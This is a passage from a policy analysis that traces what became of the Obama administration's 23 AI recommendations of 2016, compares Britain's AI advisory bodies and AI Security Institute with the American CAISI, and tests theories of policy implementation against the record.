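| 11 | Monitoring foreign AI | Reinvented, or carried out | 2025 AI Action Plan; NSPM-11 | Weak |
| 12 | Industry informs government | Reinvented, or revoked | CAISI's agreements; June 2026 order | Weak |
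| 13 | Basic and long-term research | Carried out | Research plans; annual budgets | Strong |
| 14 | Study of the AI workforce | Partly carried out, or reinvented | National AI Initiative Act | Weak |
| 15 | Report on AI and jobs | Carried out, or abandoned | The report of December 2016 | Strong |
| 16 | Care in decisions about individuals | Partly carried out | 2020 order; OMB memoranda | Weak |
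| 17 | Terms of federal grants | Abandoned, or revoked | Guidance under Biden's 2023 order | Weak |
| 18 | Ethics teaching | Partly carried out | University curricula | Weak |
| 19 | AI safety engineering | Partly carried out, or converted | NIST's framework; AISI, now CAISI | Moderate |
| 20 | International strategy | Reinvented, or partly | 2025 AI Action Plan; NSPM-11 | Weak |
| 21 | International research exchange | Carried out, or partly | G7 statements; agreements with allies | Moderate |
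| 22 | AI and cybersecurity | Carried out, or reinvented | June 2026 order; NSPM-11 | Weak |
| 23 | Single policy on autonomous weapons | Abandoned, or partly | Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | None; the directive dates from 2012 |

### How firm the totals are

Fifteen of the 23 recommendations have a second label, so the totals depend a good deal on judgement. The count of recommendations carried out ranges from two (numbers 4 and 13), using the harsher label every time, to ten, using the more lenient one.

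The totals vary less if the question is whether anyone still does the work in some form. Under the main labels, someone does for 21 of the 23 recommendations, and the alternative labels give between 18 and 22. But this is a low bar, because any government that used AI heavily would have ended up doing many of these things without advice from 2016.

Vague wording also inflates the score. Four of the seven successes (3, 9, 21 and 22) only called for someone to explore, continue, deepen or take account of something. The two abandoned recommendations called for specific products (a review of grant terms and a single weapons policy), so it is easy to see that neither was delivered.

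Strong evidence links later actions to only three of the 23 recommendations. The Obama administration carried out one of these itself, and for the other two, the later documents cite the 2016 research plan rather than the numbered list. The research plan clearly influenced later policy, but there is little evidence that the list itself influenced anyone after January 2017.

The reasons for nine of the verdicts are short:

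- Recommendation 1: institutions of every kind have looked into using AI, but nobody seems to have counted the partnerships with AI researchers that it proposed for social justice and public policy groups.
- Recommendation 3: agencies have chief AI officers and reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, though new bodies for high-risk research, the report's own example, played little part in this.
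- Recommendation 4: the NSTC set up a working group in 2018 and described it with the recommendation's own phrase.
- Recommendation 10: CAISI tests models and a committee of outside experts has a legal duty to advise on progress towards general AI, but neither is the regular report to senior officials that the subcommittee was supposed to make.
- Recommendation 11: the 2025 Action Plan gave the job to named offices, and a 2026 memorandum told the director of national intelligence to give it priority.
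- Recommendation 12: compulsory reports came in with Biden's order and went out with it, so companies again tell the government what they choose to.
- Recommendation 13: three administrations kept AI research among their budget priorities.
- Recommendation 16: agencies must still test high-impact systems, but since 2025 they no longer have to compare how those systems treat different groups.
- Recommendation 19: NIST and its AI institute took on part of a task that the 2016 report had left to professional societies.

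### Data, experts and transport

Recommendation 2 suggested an "Open Data for AI" initiative to release a large number of government datasets. Congress passed a broader measure, the OPEN Government Data Act, which Trump signed in January 2019. It made it the default for agencies to publish their data in a form that computers can read. Trump's AI order a month later also told agencies to improve access to data. The act can't have come from the recommendation, because members of Congress had introduced the first version in April 2016, six months before the report. Data published under the act may still lack the labels and documentation that make it useful for training a model.

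Recommendation 5 called on agencies to involve enough technical experts when writing rules for products that use AI. Recommendation 6 called on them to use every kind of appointment and exchange to bring in people who knew the technology. Agencies made more progress on hiring than on rule-making. Chief AI officers are responsible for their agency's own AI, not for its rules about AI outside the agency, and few agencies published the plans for regulating AI that Trump's 2019 order called for.

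Progress on hiring has also been uneven. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house team of software designers and engineers. Fifteen months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. It also gave the government's personnel office 120 days to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts to call on when needed. This is close to what Recommendation 6 proposed, though only for national security.

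The three transport recommendations mostly described work already under way. The Transportation Department had published its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, a month before the report recommended that it keep developing one. A year later it issued an update, which the White House described as "non-regulatory guidance". In October 2017 Trump signed a memorandum to let states and cities try drone operations that aviation rules prohibited. The department would probably have continued its own programme without Recommendation 9.

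Recommendation 7 called for the department to work with industry on sharing more data. The road safety regulator has gone further, and since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. But researchers who want to study near misses or ordinary driving still depend largely on what companies will release.

Recommendation 8 was the most expensive of the three. It called for an automated air traffic system that could handle both piloted and autonomous aircraft. NASA was already working on traffic management for low-flying drones. In July 2025 Congress provided about $12.5 billion to modernize air traffic control, but much of that is for replacing old radar and communications equipment. The government is paying to improve the existing system, which it has to do before it can build the recommended one.

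### Workforce, grants and teaching

Recommendation 14 called for NSTC groups to study the "AI workforce pipeline", meaning how the country would get enough researchers, specialists and users. Congress later required a study in the National AI Initiative Act, but it was about how AI would affect workers in general. The National Academies published it as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in November 2024. The AI in Government Act covered the supply of AI workers, but only for the government itself. Both laws addressed parts of the recommendation, but neither assigned the work to the NSTC.

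Recommendation 17 concerned software that states buy with federal money, such as programs that flag suspicious benefit claims. The rules for federal agencies don't cover this software, because states run it. The Executive Office of the President gave an example, from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, of how such a program could go wrong. Suppose a model trained to spot false names learns that a first name nobody else has is often invented. People from a small ethnic group with its own naming customs will also have unusual first names, so the model will wrongly flag more of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the training data represents the population accurately, because the group is small.

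The recommendation would have used grant terms to require evidence that a system was effective and fair. No general review of grant terms appears to have followed. Biden's 2023 order came closest, by telling the health and agriculture departments to advise states on automated systems in benefit programmes. Both published their advice in April 2024, but it was weaker than a grant condition, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

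Recommendation 18, on teaching ethics, security, privacy and safety, was aimed mainly at universities. Many now teach these subjects, and the professional societies' curriculum guidelines for computer science include ethics in the core. But the 2013 guidelines already had a section on social and professional issues, and the main accrediting body for computing degrees already expected graduates to understand ethical and security issues. The 2016 report's more demanding point was that ethics needs "technical capability" alongside it. Its example was a photo-captioning program that did well in general tests but labelled some dark-skinned faces as gorillas. Knowing that racism is wrong would not have been enough to catch the error, because someone also had to think of testing how the program labelled faces in particular. It is much harder to say how many courses teach students to think of such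 tests, so "partly carried out" is a cautious guess.

### International work

Recommendation 21 was to expand the government's discussions of AI with other countries. In 2016 it was already talking with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy, among others, and the State Department expected privacy, the safety of automated vehicles and long-term effects on jobs to become international issues. The discussions continued through the worst of OSTP's staff shortage. According to the White House, OSTP led the American delegations to G7 technology meetings in 2017 and 2018 and negotiated a joint statement on AI in March 2018. The Trump administration also signed a first science and technology agreement with the United Kingdom. Some continuity with the 2016 work is likely, since the same office was working in some of the same forums, but allies would have raised AI anyway.

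The government-wide strategy in Recommendation 20 took longer, and its purpose changed. Officials in 2016 wanted a list of topics on which countries might cooperate, but their successors were mostly concerned with separating allies from rivals. The international diplomacy and security part of the 2025 Action Plan is largely about exporting American AI and limiting China's influence. NSPM-11 then required the secretary of state to develop a strategy for engaging allies on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, and for sharing intelligence findings with them. That strategy does not cover the safety of automated vehicles or the future of employment.

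### Jobs: published on time, then dropped

Recommendation 15 set the only deadline among the 23, and the Obama administration met it with eleven days to spare by publishing *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. The report fully satisfied the recommendation as written, but almost nothing came of its advice for a decade.

That advice was a response to how little protection workers had. The Executive Office of the President reported that fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment benefits, the lowest share in at least 50 years. Fewer than 20 states had enough reserves to pay benefits through one year of recession. The largest federal job-training programme trained only about 175,000 people a year. The proposed wage insurance was meant for experienced workers who lost their jobs and had to start over. They earned at least 10% less on average, and those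 with more than 20 years' experience lost nearly a quarter of their pay.

The report also suggested opening Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helps workers who lose their jobs to imports, to people displaced by automation. Instead, Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022. Companies added $300 million to the first Trump administration's grants for science and computing education, but that money helps teenagers choosing a career more than mid-career workers whose jobs are automated.

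In March 2020 Congress enacted something like the report's unemployment proposals. It added weeks of benefits and extended them to gig workers, who find short jobs through apps and whom the ordinary unemployment system usually doesn't cover. Congress was responding to the pandemic, not AI, and the programmes ended in September 2021.

Lawmakers returned to the subject in 2026 as fears of AI layoffs grew. Many of the bills before Congress would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The most ambitious proposal on benefits is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden released in draft on October 23 with three other Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. The comparison below draws on the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure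 Wage Security* (2026) and Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026).

| | Obama administration's report, 2016 | Wyden's bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment benefits | 26 weeks in every state | New federal minimum standards |
| When unemployment is high | Up to 52 more weeks, or 78 in all | 52 weeks in all, once the rate reaches 8.5% |
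| Workers outside the system | Health and retirement benefits that don't depend on one employer | An allowance for jobseekers, including gig workers |
| Workers displaced by AI | Wage insurance for those who take a lower-paid job | "Transition Wages" for those who study or retrain |
| Money | Raise job-training funds from $3 billion to $18 billion | A separate draft bill would tax data centres |

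Wage insurance pays displaced workers to take a new job quickly, even a worse one, so that they stay in work, whereas Transition Wages pay them to wait and train for a better one. Which is wiser depends on whether AI leaves better jobs to train for, and nobody knew that in either year.

Wyden's bill reinvents the 2016 recommendation. The Senate Finance Committee traces the bill to his own earlier proposal for unemployment insurance and doesn't mention the 2016 report. Outside Congress, Litan (2026) estimated the cost of a new kind of insurance for workers in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues, much as the Obama administration did, that uncertainty about the scale of job losses doesn't justify waiting.

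The lost decade has done little harm so far, at least from AI. Blake notes that widespread AI-driven unemployment has not arrived. But a safety net should be repaired before a crisis, because states need time to build up reserves and change their rules. The bill was still a draft with only Democratic sponsors, and Trump could veto it.

### Weapons: one department's policy

Recommendation 23 asked the government to complete a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law. Among other things, that law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage. In 2016, the Executive Office of the President said officials from several agencies were in "active, ongoing" discussions about such a policy.

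The Defense Department already had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued as deputy secretary in November 2012. It requires senior officials to approve a weapon that can select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, once before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The department must also test such weapons rigorously and train the people who use them. The directive does not ban or encourage autonomous weapons.

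The first Trump administration left the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons in force, and in January 2023 Biden's deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The policy grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense. The new version added ethical principles, a flowchart that takes officials through the decisions, and a working group to help them. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits and mainly made the existing procedure easier to follow.

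But a directive binds only the department that issues it, so the Defense Department's does not cover the CIA, which had a seat on the 2016 AI subcommittee and has used armed drones. In March 2026, a Congressional Research Service (2026) primer still presented US policy on these weapons as a Defense Department directive, so it is unlikely that a public government-wide policy had replaced it, though a classified one could exist.

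NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, is the closest thing to a successor. It replaces Biden's national security memorandum on AI and covers the military, the intelligence agencies and anyone else with a national security role. But on weapons it instructs only the defense secretary, who had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and must then review it every year. The public text doesn't mention international humanitarian law, though it provides for a classified annex, which might contain more.

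The 90 days ended on September 3. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The content of the update matters because the weapons have changed since 2012. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a single drone or missile, while the important decisions increasingly happen in software that connects many of them. For example, a program could watch video from a hundred drones, pick out a truck and send the nearest drone to destroy it. A reviewer who examined only that drone might find a simple machine that follows orders.

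Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover software as well. By their own account its wording already does, since the test is whether a system can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention, regardless of whether it is hardware or software. Much of the problem therefore lies in how officials apply the definition. Bondar and Mande also suggest a broader rule that would cover any military AI agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That could include programs that sort intelligence or schedule fuel deliveries, and senior officials can review only so many systems carefully. The Just Security article's more modest position, that the definitions need tightening but not an overhaul, seems better.

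Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been expanding its autonomous warfare programs much faster than its rules for them. It set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then asked for roughly $54 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the command on September 30. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by December a memo had set deadlines for getting it running. Senior officials can manage to approve a few unusual weapons one at a time. If autonomy becomes normal, the same procedure could drift into a formality even if its wording never changes.

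Congress may put some limits into law. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A statute could cover agencies that the directive doesn't.

"Abandoned" is therefore a harsh label for Recommendation 23, but probably the right one. The 2012 directive is a success for the people who wrote it, but the 2016 report recommended something broader, and there is no sign that anyone finished it.

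### Cybersecurity: from a vague line to the centre

Recommendation 22 was among the vaguest of the 23. It called for agencies' plans to "account for" how AI and cybersecurity affect each other, and for people working on one to consult people working on the other.

The thinking behind it was good, though. Designing secure software takes experts a lot of time, and the Executive Office of the President expected that automating some of this work could make many more systems secure at much lower cost. It had fresh evidence from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final on August 4, 2016 had programs compete to find and repair software flaws without human help. The office also recognized that AI systems would themselves need protection, and that AI would be useful in attack as well as defence. But the report had no plan for a system that found flaws faster than people could repair them.

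Ten years later, Anthropic's Mythos made that problem urgent, and the White House responded with the June 2026 order on how AI affects cybersecurity.

NSPM-11, signed three days later, addresses the other half of the recommendation, the security of AI itself. It gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American models. The partners could share intelligence about threats, jointly attack a model to find its weaknesses, vet staff or improve data centre security. The memorandum lists "distillation" attacks among the dangers, in which an outsider copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Defence and intelligence officials had until the same date to write basic security practices for AI across national security agencies.

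The government is now doing what Recommendation 22 proposed and much more, with named agencies and dates. The recommendation probably had little to do with this. The NSA sat on the 2016 subcommittee, but it would have taken an interest in hacking without the report, and the June order came within weeks of the alarm over Mythos.

DARPA's work is better evidence of continuity. From 2023 to 2025 it ran a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams used large language models to find and repair flaws in widely used software. As in 2016, it arranged for the competitors' code to become freely available. Even this work began before the recommendation, since the first contest ended two months before the report came out.

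## Britain's early recommendations, for comparison

American presidents cancel each other's orders, and Congress rarely passes an AI law except inside a larger bill. A British prime minister usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so the government can usually pass the laws it wants. If American AI policy is fragile mainly because the parties alternate and Congress is deadlocked, British policy should have lasted longer and become law more easily.

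On October 12, 2016, the day the Obama administration published its 23 recommendations, Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, compared the two reports with a third from the European Parliament and thought that all three might have been prepared independently. That is nearly right, since the British committee mentioned the White House workshops but had sent its report to be printed on September 13, a month before the American recommendations came out.

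### The commission of 2016

The committee could question and advise ministers, but ministers didn't have to follow its recommendations. It had taken up AI because the government couldn't produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. Like the Americans, the MPs thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field. They were more worried that nobody was in charge of thinking about it. They quoted the head of Nesta, an innovation charity, who had written that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

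They therefore recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Lawyers, philosophers and members of the public would sit on it alongside computer scientists. It would set principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". None of the 23 American recommendations gave anyone the job of advising on such limits.

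The committee had heard about two British precedents. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge that study catastrophic risks suggested something like Mary Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the early 1980s. That inquiry was temporary, but Parliament followed it in 1990 with a law that created a permanent fertility regulator. Nesta preferred the model of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body that advised governments for about 40 years until ministers closed it. The MPs' design was closer to Nesta's and would have given Britain continuous advice, but a standing commission without a statute lasts only as long as ministers support it.

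The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the idea nine days after the report, and the government replied on January 16, 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The next day the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expert advice in setting principles and regulation. That word suggests less than a promise to create a new body, and no standing commission at the Turing Institute followed.

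Within the year, the government used the 2017 Budget to announce a body with a similar function, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would advise on the safe and ethical use of AI. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) traced the decision in part to a recommendation from the Royal Society and the British Academy, and the British Academy also linked the centre to that joint work. The MPs may have helped by drawing attention to the gap, but it is safer to describe their recommendation as "reinvented" than as "carried out".

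The government's agreement to a proposal did not guarantee action either. In March 2015 it promised a robotics leadership council, but 19 months later the MPs found no sign of one.

### The bodies that came out of the Hall–Pesenti review

In March 2017 the government announced a different kind of review, led by industry and focused on helping AI companies grow. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, led it. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (2017) published their report that October as *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*. The government and industry took up its proposals in an AI Sector Deal in April 2018.

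The Hall–Pesenti review got results quickly. According to the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), by June 2018 ministers were setting up an AI Council of outside advisers and an Office for AI inside government, as well as the data ethics centre. The review had advantages over the MPs' report because ministers had asked for it, industry supported it, and it offered economic growth, whereas the MPs' commission might have proposed limits.

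Few of these arrangements lasted much more than five years.

| Body | Origin | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Council | Hall–Pesenti review | Disbanded in May or June 2023 |
| Office for AI | Hall–Pesenti review | Apparently absorbed into the science department's AI Policy Directorate around the end of 2023 |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2017 Budget | Lost its advisory board in August or September 2023; renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024 |

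Hall described the first closures to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She had sat on the AI Council and helped develop the 2021 national AI strategy, but could no longer say whether Britain had a functioning AI strategy. She thought she was probably still the national AI skills champion, though nobody had told her either way. The Office for AI still existed and had grown, but she had heard that it was mostly organizing that autumn's international summit on AI safety. Six weeks later, the same committee heard evidence from an official in an AI Policy Directorate.

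Computer Weekly's *Experts call for government to look beyond AI safety* dates the end of the ethics centre's board to September, a month later than Hall did, and reports that the government wanted to draw on a pool of outside experts instead. A pool can offer wider knowledge, but a board meets even when ministers have no questions for it, and Hall wanted a new council so that somebody would "hold the Government's feet to the fire".

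Hall was clearly attached to bodies that her own review had produced, but she told the peers that it was "not like everything has stopped". The public research funder was still paying for AI research and doctoral training centres, which she considered a continuation of the strategy. In the United States, too, support for AI research lasted better than the arrangements for giving advice.

The Conservatives led the government throughout this period, so a change of party does not explain why the bodies set up by Theresa May's government closed or changed form under Rishi Sunak. Hall blamed a change of priorities in March 2023, when ChatGPT was attracting wide attention and ministers turned to the dangers of the most powerful models. The government had just published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. Hall still agreed with its principles, but thought Britain now needed more regulation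 and perhaps a specialist agency to coordinate it.

### From taskforce to Security Institute

In 2023 Sunak's government created a taskforce on large AI models to pursue the new priority. Hall recalled that its original purpose was to consider whether Britain should develop its own large language model. It soon concentrated on safety and national security, and by September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, with Ian Hogarth as its chair. It became the AI Safety Institute that November.

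Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute, but in February 2025 changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a statement to MPs (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said that the economic benefits of AI depended on dealing with its risks, and emphasized national security and crime.

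The AI Security Institute's work changed less than its name. In a written answer in July 2025, a minister still described its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute has since published research on how chatbots persuade people, which an agency focused narrowly on security might well not have studied. It has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed to four to seven months.

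A bigger disruption came from within the Labour Party when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the science department, which included the institute. Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) noted that the department had lasted little more than three years. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the reorganization a mistake because it split the department's work among three others with wider responsibilities.

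The institute probably gained from the move. It is now closer to the prime minister, and in October 2026 the finance minister announced an extra £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). But it also now depends more on the next prime minister's opinion of it.

### No statute, and voluntary access

The institute has no statute of its own, and companies have no legal duty to let it test their models. Labour had intended to go further. In January 2025, the government agreed that AI needed specific legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

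Seventeen months later there was still no such law. In a Lords debate on June 4, 2026, recorded in Hansard (2026), Lord Holmes attacked the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and called for an AI bill. The AI Security Institute isn't asking for new powers over companies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, said the institute was not seeking to "mandate requirements" and wanted to help the industry develop standards.

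Labour MP Anneliese Dodds had already asked a minister whether the voluntary approach needed a review, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. She pointed out that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualized images. This is a fair criticism of the policy but not of the institute's testers, who had no power to stop the release even if they had found the problem. The minister replied that existing law made a number of the images illegal.

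In June 2026 another minister told the Lords, in the debate *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, that the institute had early access to models because developers respected it. But in September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute was not expected to get access to new models from either company, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Both companies still cooperated with the government, and the following month they offered a new government biosecurity laboratory credits for using their models. The laboratory uses models to detect diseases, so it can't replace testing models before their release.

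Parliament's supervision of the institute is also fairly weak. In a letter of September 7, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet and had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### The two institutes compared

| | British AI Security Institute | American CAISI |
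|---|---|---|
| Location | Cabinet Office, after a move from the science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Statute of its own | None | None |
| Money | An extra £120 million, announced in October 2026 | About $11 million a year; $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Leadership in 2026 | Two directors | One head removed after a few days, then another appointed |
| After a change of party | Kept, and renamed within eight months | Kept, and renamed within five months |
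| Companies' cooperation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The British institute is much better funded than CAISI. The Treasury announced the £120 million increase without saying how many years it would cover, but even spread over five years, the increase alone would come to £24 million a year, more than double CAISI's current budget.

Neither institute is secure against a hostile leader. Burnham moved the British institute as part of a general reorganization, and a commerce secretary renamed the American one, now CAISI, by announcement. CAISI has slightly more formal protection because Congress named it in the fiscal 2026 spending instructions, whereas British ministers have more freedom to divide up a department's budget. The British institute depends less on any one manager because its two directors sign jointly, as in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete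 and Burnikell, 2026).

Britain's record is evidence that AI bodies don't disappear only because the other party wins, and that frontier AI companies don't escape binding rules only because Congress is deadlocked. Britain's AI Council disappeared while the same party was in power, and its Safety Institute survived a change of party. Labour won a large majority in 2024 and said that it wanted binding rules, but it had not passed them two years later. The British system cannot be the obstacle either, since it produced a lasting fertility regulator after the Warnock inquiry.

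The comparison can't show the causes, because Britain differs from the United States in too many ways. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and Hall told the peers that these companies would look to Washington for regulation. She exaggerated when she said that Europe had none of them, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a British government has less power over OpenAI or Anthropic than an American government has. The British government may have held back from legislating for fear that companies would withhold their models or invest elsewhere, which an American government has less reason to worry about.

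The two countries also influence each other. They announced their safety institutes within days of each other in November 2023, tested models together in 2024, and dropped "Safety" from the institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025. The first renaming may have influenced the second, or both governments may have been responding to the same change in political mood. The survival of both institutes is therefore weaker evidence than two independent cases would be. Each institute has also faced only one change of governing party, and both new governments could see a use for an office that tests AI for threats to national security.

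## Which explanations of survival fit the record

Elections alone can't explain which policies last, because some British and American AI bodies outlived the governments that created them and others closed under the party that had set them up. Political scientists have studied policy survival since the 1970s. Most of their theories come from cases outside AI, so the AI record is a reasonable test of them.

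Many of these theories cover a stage of policymaking that the 2016 report never reached. According to *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), implementation begins only after a legislature has passed a law and committed money, or a court has ruled. The 23 recommendations had neither legislation nor funding, so the theories apply better to the orders, offices and plans that came later.

### How many people have to agree

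In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal attempt to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California. The government would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and the companies that leased them would hire local workers. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that the money was available, local officials seemed willing and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character": too many people had to reach agreements and then keep them.

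They counted 70 separate agreements. If each has the same probability *p* and none affects the others, the chance of getting all 70 is *p*⁷⁰.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Agreements needed to push the chance below half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 in 10 million | 4 |
| 90% | 6 in 10,000 | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

The calculation gives such low odds of success because it assumes that a refusal is final, that officials negotiate each agreement separately, and that the programme needs every one of them. Small changes to these assumptions raise the odds greatly. If officials can ask up to three times for each agreement, with an 80% chance each time, they have a 99.2% chance of getting any one agreement and a 57% chance of getting all 70. If they instead negotiate the agreements in seven packages of ten, with an 80% chance for each package, the chance of getting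 all of them is 21%.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) found that the result depends on such assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The table is best read as a warning about long chains of approval.

Dean Ball, who drafted the 2025 AI Action Plan at OSTP, shortened the approval process. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview after he left the government, Ball said that he sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which split clearance into 20 to 40 parallel negotiations. Agencies saw the whole document only at the end, and even then had to approve only their own parts. An agency that objected could hold up a few items but had little chance of stalling the rest.

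He also made agreement easier by leaving "shalls" out of the plan. An agency can easily approve a suggestion, but agreement gets harder later, when somebody has to find staff and money. A year after publication, the government had completed very few of the plan's recommendations.

The research computing resource, the NAIRR, also did better than the original model would predict. Its pilot could continue even if it lost some private partners. If a project has 25 possible partners, each with an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 0.4%, but the chance that at least 20 join is 62%.

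Compulsory reporting on frontier models, by contrast, needed few agreements, since a president could order it, one department could run it and only a handful of companies had to comply. It began within months and ended in a day. Pressman and Wildavsky's count of agreements helps explain how fast a policy starts. Judging how long it will last requires counting the agreements needed to end it, and ending the reporting duty took only one.

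### Clear goals, vagueness and conflict

From 1979 Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian worked out a list of conditions under which a law is likely to achieve its aims. They developed it partly through case studies, including school desegregation and California's controls on coastal building. The usual version has six conditions:

1. The objectives are clear and consistent.
2. The law rests on a sound theory of what causes the problem.
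3. The law gives the officials in charge enough power, money and legal backing.
4. Those officials are skilful and committed.
5. Interest groups and political leaders keep supporting the law.
6. Changes in society or in other policies don't undermine it.

Compulsory reporting met the first four conditions about as well as any AI policy has, with a numerical threshold, a legal power behind it and a department that wanted to run it. It lost the fifth when Trump returned to office. But the research plan had vague objectives and no money of its own, yet most of its headings have lasted ten years. The AI in Government Act, with much clearer tasks and deadlines, had a poor record in its first two years.

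Sabatier and Mazmanian could correctly reply that the act lacked committed officials. But their list doesn't rank the conditions, so an analyst can nearly always find an unmet one to blame for a failure. The list is more useful as a checklist for drafting laws than for predicting which policies survive.

Richard Matland proposed a simpler scheme in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), which sorts policies by how vague they are and how much conflict they cause. He argued that different factors decide the outcome in each group. The examples in the table are his.

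| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | Resources decide (eradicating smallpox) | Power decides (busing pupils to desegregate schools) |
| **Vague policy** | Local conditions decide (Head Start, for young children) | The strength of local coalitions decides (community action agencies) |

The AI cases fit this scheme well. The duty to appoint chief AI officers was clear and caused little conflict, and agencies appointed them. The reporting duty was clear and contested, so it lasted as long as its supporters held the White House. The research plan was vague and uncontroversial, and each agency did what suited its own research. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was vague and, by 2025, contested. It had the most effect where officials wrote parts of it into binding rules.

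Matland's two dimensions are related because vague wording often keeps conflict low, as it probably did on the 2016 subcommittee. This kind of success may have little practical value. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) argues that a policy only sets out what should happen, and that problems get solved when people change what they do. An agency could follow the research plan and still fund what it would have funded anyway.

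Conflict over a policy can also change while the policy stays much the same. In 2025 Lutnick treated AI safety testing as a cover for censorship and regulation. A year later, after Mythos, officials in the same administration wanted more testing. Matland's scheme describes both moments well but does not explain the change.

### Windows and supporters

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is more helpful on that point. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews, mostly with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He found that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. A "policy window" opens briefly when all three come together, for example after a disaster or an election, and advocates who already have a proposal can then get it adopted.

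In late 2016 the Obama administration had proposals, but most people saw no urgent problem and the political conditions were about to get worse. ChatGPT made AI seem like an urgent problem in 2022, and Mythos did again in 2026. Each time, officials turned to ideas already in circulation, such as company reports and tests before release.

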